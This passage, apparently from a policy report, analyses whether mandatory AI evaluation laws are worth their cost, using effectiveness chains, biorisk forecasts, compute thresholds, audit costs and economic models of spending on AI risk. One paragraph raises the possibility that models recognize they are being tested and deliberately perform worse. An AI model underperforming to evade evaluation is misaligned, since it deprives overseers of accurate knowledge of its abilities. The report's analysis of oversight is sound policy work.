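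The underwriters have no claims records for such events, so each probability they estimate is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Vivid detail can also make a scenario feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. This is one reason to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues expect that pricing a specific chain of events will also restrain exaggerated fears. The total will still leave out anything nobody imagined, and it may count some losses twice where scenarios overlap.

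The scenarios also help show which harms a law could affect. A rule that requires evaluators to test models for help with biological weapons would not reduce the risk from faulty software in a power grid. In the example, the pathogen accounts for half of the expected loss, so the value of mandatory evaluations would depend heavily on whether evaluators were able to recognize a model that could help make one, and on what the developer would then have to do.

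## Estimating how much harm a mandate would prevent

In the last example, the pathogen scenario made up half of the expected loss, yet a law requiring every American model to be tested for biological dangers might prevent none of it. The evaluators could miss the danger, the developer could ignore their report, or the terrorists could use a foreign model. A high risk means there is much to gain from prevention, but a mandate that prevents nothing has no benefit, whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent.

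### From a legal duty to a prevented disaster

A mandatory evaluation prevents a disaster only if four things happen. The law has to cover the model that would have caused it. The evaluator has to find the danger. Somebody who controls the model, or can give orders to whoever does, then has to act on the finding, and the action has to work. Effectiveness is the product of the four:

**effectiveness = coverage × detection × action × success**

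Coverage here means the share of the risk that comes from covered models, which may be very different from the share of models that are covered. Each later figure is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well.

The hypothetical mandate discussed earlier removed a tenth of the risk. That would be the result if covered models accounted for 80 percent of the risk and each of the three later steps had a 50 percent chance of working (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1), although none of these four figures looks very low. The mandate would remove 66 percent of the risk if all four figures were 90 percent, and 24 percent if they were all 70 percent.

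Because the steps multiply, better tests are worth little if nobody has to act on the results. Two releases in April 2026 show how much the third step can vary. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the models' results on a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's safety framework had a threshold for such abilities, so the company classed the model as high-risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold and so required nothing. Anthropic chose to restrict access to the model, but a compliance audit would have found no violation if the company had released it to everyone.

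The Massachusetts amendment would at least require an evaluator to judge the danger itself, but the state could not halt development in response. The amendment's third step relies on the developer's conscience and on pressure from customers, insurers and the press. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would make that step much more reliable, but would also give officials a power they could misuse.

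Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make a mandate look less effective than it is. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, warned the reviewers of a similar model about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which long chains produce small products because people underestimate how much success at one step raises the chance of success at the next. For example, an evaluator who finds an unmistakable problem will usually have less trouble getting the developer to act. The chain also leaves out deterrence. A developer that knows an outsider will test its model may fix problems beforehand, so a mandate can work even when the evaluation finds nothing.

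A compute cap can work without anyone detecting a danger, so fewer steps have to succeed for it to prevent harm. Its benefit depends on compliance and on how people use the extra time, including how much each month of safety research lowers the risk.

### What developers already do voluntarily

Under the formula, a mandate's benefit is only what it adds to the baseline, and the baseline improved this autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has given a team from METR the kind of access its own employees have. Six METR employees now work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its assessments. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of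 embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Voluntary reviews can produce the public disagreement that legislators want from evaluators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

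However, readers could not check all of METR's reasoning. The same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the material could help other developers move faster, is respectable, and a legislature might well allow the same redactions.

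In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, answers no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that they are too close socially to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's published disagreement suggests that "no" is too strong. Revocability is the best of the three complaints and the one a statute would address most directly. To address the other two, a statute would also have to pay for training more evaluators and set rules on conflicts of interest.

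With these limits in mind, an analyst can fill in the chain twice, once for voluntary assessment and once for the mandate. The figures here are again invented.

| Step | Voluntary assessment | Mandatory evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk from covered models | 70% | 80% |
| Evaluator finds the danger | 50% | 50% |
| Someone acts on the finding | 40% | 50% |
| The action works | 50% | 50% |
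| Share of the original risk removed | 7% | 10% |

The mandate reaches developers that would never have volunteered for oversight. It also helps at the third step, since a company finds it harder to ignore a report that the law makes public. But most of the 10 percent reduction in harm would have happened without the mandate, which adds only the remaining 3 points, or $30 million in the invented example.

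That calculation assumes that the voluntary programmes last. The mandate adds 3 points if they do and 10 if they collapse. If both outcomes are equally likely, it adds an average of 6.5 points, or $65 million. More than half of this comes from the mandate's permanence, so a defender should spend at least as much effort arguing that pledges lapse as arguing that mandatory tests are better.

A law can also leave oversight weaker than it would have been without the law. If it requires only a yearly compliance audit, a company that now lets evaluators see almost everything may decide that the legal minimum is enough. Legislators can reduce this risk by writing the minimum so that it doesn't replace deeper access, but they can't oblige a company to keep giving more access than the law requires.

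### What biorisk forecasts imply about safeguards

Invented percentages show how the chain works, but a real case for a mandate needs estimates from people who know the subject. The best available estimates come from biology. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how that chance would change if AI systems gained certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

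The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if, in addition, AI companies kept their most capable models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks, and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and jailbreaks are tricks people use to get a model to answer dangerous requests.

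Based on the medians, the two measures together remove about 68 percent of the total risk, or nearly nine-tenths of the part that AI added. Using either figure as the effectiveness of an AI evaluation law would be a serious mistake, because part of the reduction comes from DNA screening. That is a separate policy, which AI evaluators cannot impose and which *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes as largely voluntary for decades. The experts' estimates also assume that the safeguards are in place, while an evaluation law only makes developers more likely to adopt them.

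Suppose that the AI safeguards alone would achieve half of the reduction, lowering the risk from 1.25 to 0.825 percent, and that developers have an 80 percent chance of adopting them without the law and a 95 percent chance with it. The baseline risk is then 0.91 percent, and the risk under the law is about 0.85 percent. The law would therefore cut the baseline risk by 7 percent, roughly a tenth of the headline figure, even if the experts' estimates are all correct.

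Righetti's study helps estimate the harm that such safeguards are meant to reduce. It covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model multiplies the number of people with enough money and education by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past other obstacles and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths that would follow. Most of the inputs are Righetti's own judgments, informed by case studies, surveys and interviews.

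In the main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make an influenza-like virus by 10 percentage points and also helps with planning. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 percent, because Righetti thinks the newly capable graduates are less likely to try than trained biologists are. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a value of a statistical life of $8.75 million. A mandate that removed 1 percent of the added risk would therefore be worth about $1 billion a year worldwide, but only once AI had reached those abilities. The 90 percent range for the risk in this scenario is 0.15 to almost 13 percent. Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts, gave medians that were close to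 Righetti's, though sometimes lower. They had read the reasoning first, which may have anchored them.

A laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 had not reached those abilities. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Among those with only internet access, 6.6 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of those who also had AI models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. Their median prediction for the AI group was 27 percent, and the virologists among them predicted 40 percent.

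After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That reduction seems about right, because only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, far too few to rule out a modest effect, and today's models are well ahead of those in the trial. The experts in Williams and colleagues' study also greatly underestimated AI on another measure. Most thought that it would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but a model did so within months. An estimate of a mandate's effectiveness could therefore overstate the present danger if it relies on written tests alone, or be badly out of date if it relies on the laboratory trial.

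### Converting test scores into expected harm

An evaluator's report usually gives a score, but a legislature needs to know what harm the score implies. Anterola and colleagues propose a common method for making the conversion. For each route to harm, they calculate:

**expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success**

The method is to calculate the expected harm from each route with and without AI, then add up the differences. Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at a type of fraud, that 1 percent succeed and that each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5 percent, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so AI has added $80 million. The next step is to adjust for who can use the model. If the developer admits only vetted customers and this cuts dangerous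 use by 90 percent, the added harm falls to $8 million.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the developer's safeguards would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. An auditor could test whether they do by measuring how often false identities get past the customer checks and how often jailbreaks work. These measurements would replace a guess at the fourth step in the chain, whether the action works.

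The dollar figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs for illustration. Varying only the $500 billion estimate across its range of $100 billion to $1 trillion moves the added harm from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defensive AI is probably strongest. Even if defenders prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion that unrestricted access is dangerous is more reliable than the dollar estimate.

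The $1 billion mark comes from the definition of a catastrophe in California's law, and it can distract from the mandate's benefit. Suppose an evaluation leads a developer to adopt safeguards that stop 90 percent of dangerous use. The remaining harm, $6.8 billion a year, is still far above the mark, yet the safeguards have prevented $61 billion. (The mark is also for a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.)

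Anterola and colleagues could not produce a similar estimate for biological weapons. There have been too few sophisticated attacks in modern history to calculate success rates, and no existing test is at once hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover the whole path from idea to attack. An attacker has to plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and deliver the weapon. AI already scores very well on questions about planning, but a better plan is of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work. The paper notes that AI design tools and automated laboratories are starting to make the later stages easier, so this protection may not last. An evaluation law that counted correct answers about planning would not measure how much AI helps with the laboratory work that can hold attackers back.

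### Which models a compute threshold covers

All of these estimates apply only to models the law covers, and most of the laws define coverage partly by training compute. More compute generally produces a more capable model, but it predicts general ability much better than any one dangerous skill. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European Union's threshold, yet GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps on average in the 32-step network attack. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while running. Anterola and colleagues report that on the same test, giving models ten times as much text to work with improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Capability can therefore differ greatly between models on the same side of the threshold, and within a single model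 depending on how much compute it uses while running.

The number of models a mandate would cover is also hard to predict. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and 2 exceeded California's threshold of 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning projected how fast the world's AI compute would grow, how much of it would go into training, and how developers would divide it between large and small models.

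| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028, median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The ranges depend on the model's assumptions and could easily be too narrow. For the growth of AI compute, Kumar and Manning averaged two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, and gave the lower one three times the weight, a choice they call subjective. Their historical data also omit many smaller models. The count may also differ from the number of models a given law would govern, because it includes models sold only in China, which neither American nor European rules would reach, and excludes modified versions of existing models, which the rules might cover.

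Wider coverage can weaken the next step, detection. If the number of covered models grows from 2 to 81 and the number of skilled evaluators only doubles, each model gets a much shallower test. METR needs six people inside a single company. A mandate that covers 80 percent of the risk and detects half of the dangers catches more than one that covers 95 percent and detects a third.

A fixed threshold also misses more of the danger as the compute needed to train a capable model falls. The cost of using a model of a given ability has fallen steeply. Training compute may not fall as fast, but better training methods help to reduce both, and even a moderate fall would make the threshold less effective. Suppose that the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer could then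 build an equally dangerous model at California's threshold after one year, and at the EU's after a little over three.

One alternative is to set the threshold relative to the largest model yet trained. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest, a steady number that evaluators could plan for. But this threshold rises as the frontier advances, so models with a dangerous ability would fall outside oversight even sooner than under a fixed threshold.

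A compute threshold is still a good first filter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and 100 models exceed the threshold, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Evaluators could find up to 9 of the 10 dangerous models by examining only those 100. The small developers of the other 900 would only have to confirm how much compute they used. New abilities also tend to appear first in the largest models, so by the time cheaper models have them, evaluators know what to test for and defenders have had some warning. Legislatures should not, however, treat models below the threshold as safe. How to let the threshold be revised without a new statute each time is a problem of legal drafting.

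### Dangerous models from abroad

A state can order a company with offices and customers in the country to open its files. It has little power over a foreign developer with neither, and none over copies of a model once that developer has put the weights online. Users who download the weights can also remove the safeguards, which is why Anterola and colleagues allow for open models doing more harm than the same models offered through a company's website.

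A domestic mandate may only delay the danger if foreign developers can build equally capable models. Suppose an evaluation keeps a dangerous ability out of American products for ten years, but a foreign developer publishes a model with the same ability after one year. If the yearly risk is constant and attackers switch to the foreign model, the mandate prevents about a tenth of the harm that a fully effective ban would have prevented. It prevents more if defenders use that year to repair software or tighten checks on DNA orders, so legislators have a reason to make sure evaluators' warnings reach defenders quickly.

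Foreign models make domestic oversight useless only if they are equally capable, equally easy to get and already available. A defender of the mandate should estimate how many months foreign models lag behind domestic ones, and should expect critics to ask what happens if they catch up.

### When a dangerous model passes

An evaluation can also do harm by giving people false reassurance. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous and that evaluators catch 6, which the developers then fix. Of the 94 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 4 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 percent before the test. But if developers and customers treat a pass as proof of safety and drop other precautions, each missed model may do more damage than it would have done without the test. In this example, the mandate does net harm if the four missed models do, on average,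 more than two and a half times as much damage as they would have done without it.

Small tests can make a dangerous model look harmless. If a model fails a simulated attack ten times out of ten, the usual 95 percent confidence interval still allows a true success rate as high as 31 percent, which would be very useful to a criminal with a thousand targets. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and perform worse than they could. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why one Claude model seemed less helpful than its predecessor in a biology trial.

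METR (2026) found a different limit when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. The model did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that METR could not use them to set an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. METR disclosed these limitations in its published summary. A law could require every evaluator to disclose such limitations and to state which dangers its tests would probably have missed, so that readers do not mistake a pass for a guarantee of safety.

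## Are mandatory evaluations worth their cost?

An evaluation that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having if it is cheap enough. Few companies have published what they spend on evaluations, although cost should be the easiest part of the formula to fill in, because companies know what they pay their staff and auditors. The most detailed public forecast comes from an organization that wanted strict rules.

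### What evaluations cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation. The Future Society, a nonprofit, was urging negotiators to adopt stricter rules, so it had a reason to show that complying would be cheap. But it cautiously assumed that, for each model, a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, and would fail its first external evaluation and have to pay for a second.

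For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, the forecast was about €644,000 for internal evaluations, €410,000 for external ones and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of €1.4 million is 0.07 percent of the €2 billion that The Future Society expected such a model to cost. For a model a hundred times smaller, the total was about €820,000, or 1.34 percent. The amounts in euros are a better guide than the percentages, which understate the burden because the €2 billion includes the full purchase price of chips that the developer can reuse for later models.

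Even those figures look low for the kind of evaluation that Massachusetts is considering. The Future Society assumed that a top research scientist earns about €425,000 a year, so its budget for external evaluation would not cover one such salary. METR has six people working inside Anthropic. At that salary they would cost about €2.5 million a year, not counting the time of the Anthropic employees who deal with them.

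Some published percentages are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both repeat academic estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. The 17 percent figure dates from 2021, before the Act had separate rules for general-purpose models. Many compliance costs hardly grow with the size of the model, so it would be a misuse of the figure to apply it to a $1 billion model and predict a bill of $170 million. A bill of €400,000 is 17 percent of the cost of a €2.4 million system but 0.02 percent of the cost of a €2 billion one. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also points out that high costs tempt companies to obey the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as they can. This applies to developers of any size, and it means that an expensive mandate may also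 be less effective.

The official estimates for California's SB 53 cover the government's costs but not developers' costs. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants. The bill at that stage required yearly audits from 2030. Legislators then removed the audits and sent incident reports to a different agency, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated the estimate. The bill's sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If the sponsors were right, the law adds little to developers' costs. It also adds little to safety for as long as developers would have continued these practices voluntarily.

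There seems to be no official estimate of what the Illinois audits or the Massachusetts evaluations would cost a developer. The Illinois requirement covers few companies because it applies only to developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit "a significant new obligation" but does not estimate its cost. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors must follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other.

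The cost of mandatory audits would be hard to forecast because an "audit" could mean anything from reading a company's documents for perhaps a few weeks to keeping a resident team there all year. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of such a review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an audit near the top of that range, in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information check both a company's systems and its claims about them.

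Release delays could cost more than all of this, but there are no official estimates of that cost either. OpenAI has warned that frequent evaluations would slow its releases, but it is an interested party and did not say how much the delays would cost. A developer's lost sales would be a poor measure of the cost to society. Some customers will use a rival's model in the meantime, so society loses less than the developer does, but a model can also be worth much more to its users than they pay for it.

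### How effective a law has to be

An analyst who knows roughly what a law costs, but not how well it works, can turn the formula around and ask how well it would have to work:

**break-even effectiveness = cost ÷ (probability of harm × loss)**

Suppose an AI catastrophe killed a tenth of the 340 million people in the United States. Regulators value a life at about $10 million, so 34 million deaths would be a loss of $340 trillion. The median LEAP expert gave a 0.3 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If Americans died at the same rate as everyone else, the expected loss would be 0.3 percent of $340 trillion, or about $1.02 trillion.

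If a mandatory evaluation law cost $4 billion between 2027 and 2030, it would pay for itself by removing one part in 250 of the risk, because $4 billion is 0.4 percent of $1.02 trillion. The $4 billion is an assumption, not an estimate. It would be enough for ten developers to spend $100 million each per year for four years, which is far above The Future Society's forecast and leaves some room for delays. It is also a hundred times the cost of the invented mandate in earlier examples.

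| Chance of the catastrophe by 2030 | Expected loss | Share of the risk the law must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $1.02 trillion | 0.4% |
| 0.03% | $102 billion | 3.9% |
| 0.003% | $10.2 billion | 39% |
| 0.001% | $3.4 billion | More than all of it |

If the catastrophe is a hundred times less likely than the LEAP median, a law would have to remove 39 percent of the risk to be worth its cost, which is more than evaluations are likely to achieve. If the probability is below about 1 in 85,000, even a law that removed all of the risk would cost more than it was worth.

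The same calculation can start with a law's effectiveness and find the probability at which it breaks even. In the invented comparison between voluntary and mandatory evaluation, the mandate removed an extra 3 percent of the risk when the voluntary programmes lasted. A $4 billion law with that effect would break even at a probability of about 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500. A legislator who thinks the LEAP figure is several times too high could still vote for such a law, but one who thinks it is a hundred times too high could not, unless the law removed far more of the risk or cost far less.

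If the law also delayed four important models by a month each, and each delay cost users $1 billion, the total cost would be $8 billion and the break-even effectiveness would double. At a 0.3 percent risk, the law would have to remove 0.8 percent of the risk instead of 0.4 percent, which is little different, but at a 0.003 percent risk it would have to remove 78 percent.

Smaller disasters are a much weaker justification for a law this expensive. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If the damage is $100 billion, the expected loss is $16 billion, and the law must remove a quarter of the risk to justify its $4 billion cost. If the event kills 50 people and does little other damage, the loss is $500 million and the expected loss is $80 million, so even a law that removed all the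 risk would not be worth $4 billion. Anyone who defends the law by citing these likelier harms, rather than the deaths of millions, therefore has to show that it will cost much less than $4 billion. The staffing figures suggest it could, if releases don't have to wait.

### Pricing deaths on a vast scale

The $10 million in the example is the value of a statistical life, which regulators derive from what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers can estimate these amounts by asking people, or by looking at how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work or what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US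 Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Across that range, the break-even effectiveness in the example varies only between 0.24 and 0.56 percent.

The method stops making sense when the danger to each person is large. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death cannot pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and very few people could pay $1 million to avoid a one-in-ten risk. The $340 trillion loss seems unrealistic for the same reason. It is about eleven times annual American output, and no population could pay that much to save a tenth of its members.

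Each American in the example has a 0.3 percent chance of facing a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, which is a 3-in-10,000 chance of being killed. That is close to the size of risk that researchers study when they estimate the value of a life. At $10 million per life, avoiding the risk entirely would be worth $3,000 a person, or $1.02 trillion for 340 million people. This equals 0.3 percent of $340 trillion, the value of the 34 million lives the catastrophe would take. The law costs each person about $12 and, at break-even, lowers their chance of being killed by a little over one in a million. People can sensibly discuss whether that reduction is worth $12, so an analyst would do better to present the choice that way than to begin with $340 trillion.

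A 1 percent chance of human extinction is a harder case. Under the usual method, removing that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. Few people could pay that much, and researchers have little evidence about how people would behave if they had to.

Mass death may also be better or worse than the sum of the individual deaths. People who buy smoke alarms aren't thinking about a disaster in which they would also lose all their relatives and the local hospital, which suggests that the standard figure is too low. Shulman and Thornley add that American and British authorities have recommended a higher value for cancer deaths than for accidental ones because cancer is a more unpleasant way to die, and they suggest that the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague. But government spending on such dangers suggests that the figure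 is too high.

### Leaving future generations out

Shulman and Thornley argue that a government doesn't need to justify preventing extinction by the enormous number of people who would live in the future if humanity survived, and that it shouldn't. Some people consider this the main reason to prevent extinction, but many citizens reject it. It would also justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today for a minuscule reduction in the risk, because it treats the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Voters would soon remove a government that cut pensions and medical care to pay for permanently sealed underground colonies.

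They make the case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people and, using published estimates, put the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at about 1.85 percent over a decade. They then list measures the US government could take against all three for less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume these would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

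Since a catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Government analysts value future benefits less than present ones. Shulman and Thornley use the highest discount rate American agencies apply, 7 percent a year, and treat the whole benefit as if it came at the end of the decade, which reduces it to $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if benefits to people not yet born are excluded.

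The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine a great many versions of the present world, and they say the measures would prevent such a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This is a judgment, though a fairly modest one, and the programme would still break even if the reduction were about 0.06 points.

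A bigger problem with applying the result to AI evaluations is that AI safety and governance account for no more than $10 billion of the programme. Most of the money goes to preparing for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley argue that this part would be worthwhile even if it only prevented pandemics no worse than COVID-19. The programme's total benefits could therefore far exceed its costs even if the AI spending achieved nothing. An AI law's own benefits have to justify its costs. An assessment of those benefits and costs can still use Shulman and Thornley's method, which relies on values that agencies already apply to road safety and air pollution and doesn't require accepting a theory about future people.

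### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Break-even analysis tests whether a particular law is worth its cost. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) takes up a more general question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

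In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. More spending means less to consume now and a better chance of being alive later. At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth as much either way. Economists call this the first-order condition, and here it comes to:

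**s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v**

On the left, s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. The first factor on the right, η, is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second, δ, is the size of the risk. The third, v, is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so if their remaining life is valued at $10 million, v is about 180.

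For a rough lower bound, Jones multiplies a 1 percent risk by an effectiveness of 0.01 and by 180, which gives 1.8 percent of GDP. His slides from July 2025 reach the same figure with a risk ten times smaller and an effectiveness ten times greater. The results match only because these two changes cancel out. Nobody has measured the effectiveness, and the slides list the evidence for it among the open questions.

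The full calculation needs more assumptions. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
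| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2 percent. The average optimum was 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of the runs it was at least 1 percent, and in 33 percent it was zero. Spending nothing is best when:

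**ξ × T × WTP < 1**

Here ξ is the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent.

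The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the assumed value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, at the $85,000 of yearly output per person that Jones uses. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth $33,000. Even removing the whole 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model measures income and spending over ten years but values a life at 180 times consumption, which is the ratio to one year's consumption. The ratio to ten years' consumption would be 18. With that change, the test for zero spending gives about 0.3 instead of 3, so the best baseline spending is zero, and the average across the simulations would also fall sharply.

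Jones still stands by the broad conclusion, telling Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The right number could well be far above current spending even if Jones's percentages are too high. In the model, the first billion dollars of safety spending does hardly more good than the hundredth, whereas in a field that has had little money the first projects are often the best ones. But that claim about effectiveness has to be supported by evidence about particular measures.

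### What Jones's model means for a mandate

How much to spend on reducing risk is a separate question from what the law should require. A country could spend 1 percent of GDP on safety research without requiring any company to admit evaluators, or it could require evaluations without funding any research. Jones has suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety work, which would compel developers to contribute money but not to open their files.

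The model also doesn't specify what the money would buy. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether spending on safety can be separated from slowing AI down, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. Jones treats income as fixed, so the result leaves out any benefits that people lose through delay. Lashkari also notes that total investment in AI was then about 1 percent of American GDP. The model's baseline would have had the country spend sixteen times that amount on AI safety.

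On Jones's baseline assumptions, $4 billion of general spending would remove about 0.0045 percent of the risk. The evaluation law in the earlier example has to remove 0.4 percent, so it must reduce risk nearly ninety times as much per dollar. This is conceivable, because a law that costs a few dozen salaries can change how a company handles a model worth billions. But defenders of the law have to argue directly that evaluations are this effective, because Jones's model doesn't show it.

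Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons that slowing down alone would change little, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it carries on. This argument applies better to a mandate than to public spending on research, which doesn't change the companies' reasoning much. A duty that binds every company at once may change it, at least among the companies the law can reach.

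### What governments pay to avoid extinction

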